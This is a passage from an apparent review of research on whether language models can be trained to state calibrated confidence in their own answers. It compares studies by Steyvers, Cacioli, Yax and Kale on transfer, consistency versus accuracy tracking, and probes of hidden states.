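| Training | TruthfulQA | MetaMedQA (medicine) | LegalBench (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.71 / 0.23 | 0.58 / 0.33 |
| Single ratings | 0.73 / 0.18 | 0.75 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.20 |
| Comparisons | 0.63 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.27 | 0.58 / 0.27 |
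| Both | 0.76 / 0.13 | 0.79 / 0.15 | 0.66 / 0.15 |

Training on single ratings improved AUROC on all three new subjects, though the gain on law was not statistically significant. However, it made calibration worse on TruthfulQA, where ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18. Similarly, ranking transferred better than scale with the calibration reward.

Training on comparisons did not improve single ratings, and training on single ratings improved comparisons only on medical questions. When the model got one medical question of a pair right and the other wrong, it picked the one it had answered correctly 66 percent of the time before training, 74 percent after training on single ratings, and 80 percent after training on comparisons.

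Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns the two tasks as separate routines, but their results also fit a single confidence estimate that the model expresses in two ways. If training had improved that estimate, the model should have improved on both tasks. If training only taught the model to turn an existing estimate into a percentage, there is no reason for its choices between questions to improve. On this reading, the lack of transfer between tasks favors the communication explanation.

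Training on both single ratings and comparisons gave the best results for single ratings, and the researchers suggest that this is because the model forms partly shared representations of uncertainty. But the models trained on both tasks were also trained on more examples, which could account for some of the gain. Llama's ratings also improved, but its comparisons did not (0.66 after training on both tasks, against 0.69 after training on comparisons alone).

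### A planned failure and an unplanned success

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried something similar on a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, and preregistered the plan and success criteria. Before training, Gemma gave its highest confidence to 97.7 percent of trivia answers, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. Probes on its hidden states had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.84, so the model seemed to have information that training could bring into its stated confidence.

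The plan was to ask Gemma 2,000 trivia questions ten times each and set a target confidence for each question based on the number of correct answers, from 5 percent for none to 95 percent for all ten. Training was limited to the 1,107 questions where the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. This version failed, with AUROC falling to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2 to 49.6 percent. Under the registered rules, the study should have stopped there.

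Cacioli found that the filter had removed nearly every question with a low target, because Gemma had usually got all ten samples right or all ten wrong. The remaining examples taught the model to say 95 percent almost regardless of the question.

Cacioli then departed from the plan by removing the filter and training on all 2,000 questions. The resulting model had an AUROC of 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control model trained on randomly shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so learning the format was not enough to produce this result. Having chosen this version after seeing the first one fail, Cacioli treats the result as exploratory and calls for replication.

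The successful model stated a confidence of either 5 or 95 percent for nearly all of its answers. About half got 5 percent, and 22 percent of those were right. The other half got 95 percent, and 77 percent of those were right. The two values separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but they are still too extreme. Accuracy also dropped to 49.7 percent, so the training changed the answers as well as the confidence.

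The paper describes this as distilling "self-consistency", but its targets differ from those used by Steyvers and colleagues because they count *correct* samples, which requires an answer key. If Gemma gives the same wrong answer ten times, its samples agree perfectly, but its target is 5 percent. The model could therefore have learned which kinds of question it gets wrong, not how to report how much its answers vary. The AUROC of 0.999 that Cacioli gives for the ten-sample signal has the same problem, because a count that already uses the answer key will naturally predict which answers are right.

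Transfer to MMLU was limited, with AUROC rising from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose much more, from 54.2 to 77.4 percent, which is hard to explain as knowledge gained from 2,000 trivia questions. The trained model wrote its answers in a different format, and Cacioli used a different program to read them. Most of the control model's answers were unreadable, and only 66 of 498 could be included in the comparison, so the control can't rule out an effect of format on this test.

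### What models learn when they train on their own accuracy

These studies do not show what a trained model's confidence is based on. Yax and colleagues tested this by training ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedMCQA) and arithmetic. No topic appeared in both the training set and the test set, so the test questions were always at least somewhat unfamiliar.

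The multiple-choice format let the researchers calculate two quantities exactly. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it assigns to the right option. Its output consistency measures how far it concentrates probability on any option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options, and M is the number of options. Suppose a model assigns 97 percent to one of four options and 1 percent to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is right and 0.01 otherwise. A signal that follows consistency therefore misses the errors that the model makes with confidence.

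The researchers added small trainable adjustments to each model's weights and a linear probe on its final hidden state, then trained both to predict accuracy over about 80,000 to 100,000 steps. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probe's estimate had a correlation of 0.73 on the test topics. The two results differ in format as well as training, because the later estimate was read from a probe instead of stated by the model. The prompts also left out the chat format that instruction-tuned models are trained to use, which may have lowered the initial correlation.

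On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence estimate correlated more strongly with the model's consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The estimate was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option, and it never fell below 25 percent, the score for guessing among four options. On arithmetic the pattern reversed, with correlations of 0.84 for consistency and 0.99 for accuracy.

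Yax and colleagues attributed the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test used multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training set included harder multiplication as well as addition and subtraction with similar numbers. The medical and academic tests covered topics, such as ophthalmology and philosophy, that were quite separate from the training topics. To check this explanation, the researchers tested each trained model on all five versions of the question sets. The table shows the estimate's correlation with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, so a positive number means the estimate followed accuracy more closely.

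| Trained on | Tested on | Difference in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic subjects and medicine | −0.14 |
| Academic subjects or medicine | All question sets | −0.13 |

The confidence estimates of models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on other questions. Across 38,581 individual test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the estimate followed consistency instead of accuracy (correlation 0.49).

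Consistency tracking also appeared early in training, while accuracy tracking developed later. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, consistency tracking remained but accuracy tracking largely disappeared. The consistency signal therefore doesn't come only from the last layers, where the hidden state directly determines the output probabilities.

### Why this splits the verdict

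The part of the trained estimate that transfers is how concentrated the model's answers are, and it behaves as the communication explanation predicts. The models had this property before any confidence training, but their stated confidence barely reflected it. They learned to report it early in training, and it worked in every subject. Yax and colleagues compare it to first-person knowledge because the model reads it from its own state.

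The other part behaves as the self-knowledge explanation predicts. The models needed thousands of graded answers to similar questions to recognize their confident errors, and what they learned did not extend to other subjects. The researchers compare this to third-person knowledge, since an outsider could learn the same thing by watching the model's results. Xiao and colleagues' general predictor learned in much the same way from eight models' records.

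Better reporting can help when a model is unsure which of several answers is right. It helps much less when a model firmly holds a false belief about an unfamiliar subject, because these experiments found no general signal that such beliefs were doubtful. Cheang and colleagues found a similar limit for errors that resemble correct recall. As Yax and colleagues put it, a model has access only to its own beliefs, and it may have learned a false one from its training text as firmly as a true one.

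The models may have predicted accuracy as well as their information allowed, even though their reported confidence followed consistency. If a model has no information about which of its confident answers are wrong, it minimizes squared error by reporting its average accuracy at each level of consistency. This average rises with consistency in any model that is right more often than not when it is sure.

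Another possible explanation for the arithmetic result is that training, which adjusted the models' weights, made the models better at arithmetic itself, so they could work out when the original model's favored option was wrong. This too would be new knowledge from training, but about arithmetic rather than the model. The experiments used no written reasoning and no very large models, so larger models that reason at length might have a more general sense of their errors.

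### Confidence before and after solving

Yax and colleagues asked for a prediction before the model answered, but some information may become available only later. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models with about 7 to 32 billion parameters to state their chance of success before solving a problem and again afterwards. The problems covered factual recall, logic and mathematics.

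Confidence stated after answering was usually better than confidence stated before, though most of the improvements were modest. The largest were in mathematics, where the average AUROC of the two closed models rose from 0.61 to 0.77. Working through a problem evidently gives a model information about its chances of being right that it didn't have when it first read the question. To that extent, a poor estimate beforehand comes from a lack of information rather than a failure to report it.

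Kale also trained linear probes on the open models' hidden states at both moments. The table shows by how much the probes' AUROC exceeded that of the stated confidence.

| Subject | Before solving | After solving |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Logic | +0.09 | +0.15 |

The probes did better in every case, which supports the communication explanation both before and after solving. In logic, the gap was larger after solving, so the models' reports seem to have reflected only part of the information that solving added to their hidden states. However, the probes were trained on about a thousand marked answers per subject, so question difficulty may explain part of the gap.

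The distillation in the title tries to recover the later information in advance. Kale first trains a probe on hidden states from after the solution to estimate the chance that the answer is right. A second predictor then learns to reproduce this estimate from the hidden states before the solution, by minimizing

Σ_i (ĉ_i − t_i)²

where t_i is the first probe's estimate for question i and ĉ_i is the second predictor's. Once trained, the second predictor needs only the question, which makes it much cheaper than waiting for a full solution.

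Kale reports that this predictor recovers much of the improvement in calibration, needs few examples and works on new datasets within the same subject area. That so few examples are enough suggests that the earlier hidden states already contain most of the information the predictor needs. But the predictor is a formula outside the model and doesn't change the confidence the model states. Like any probe that reads only the prompt, it also can't detect an error the model makes partway through a calculation.
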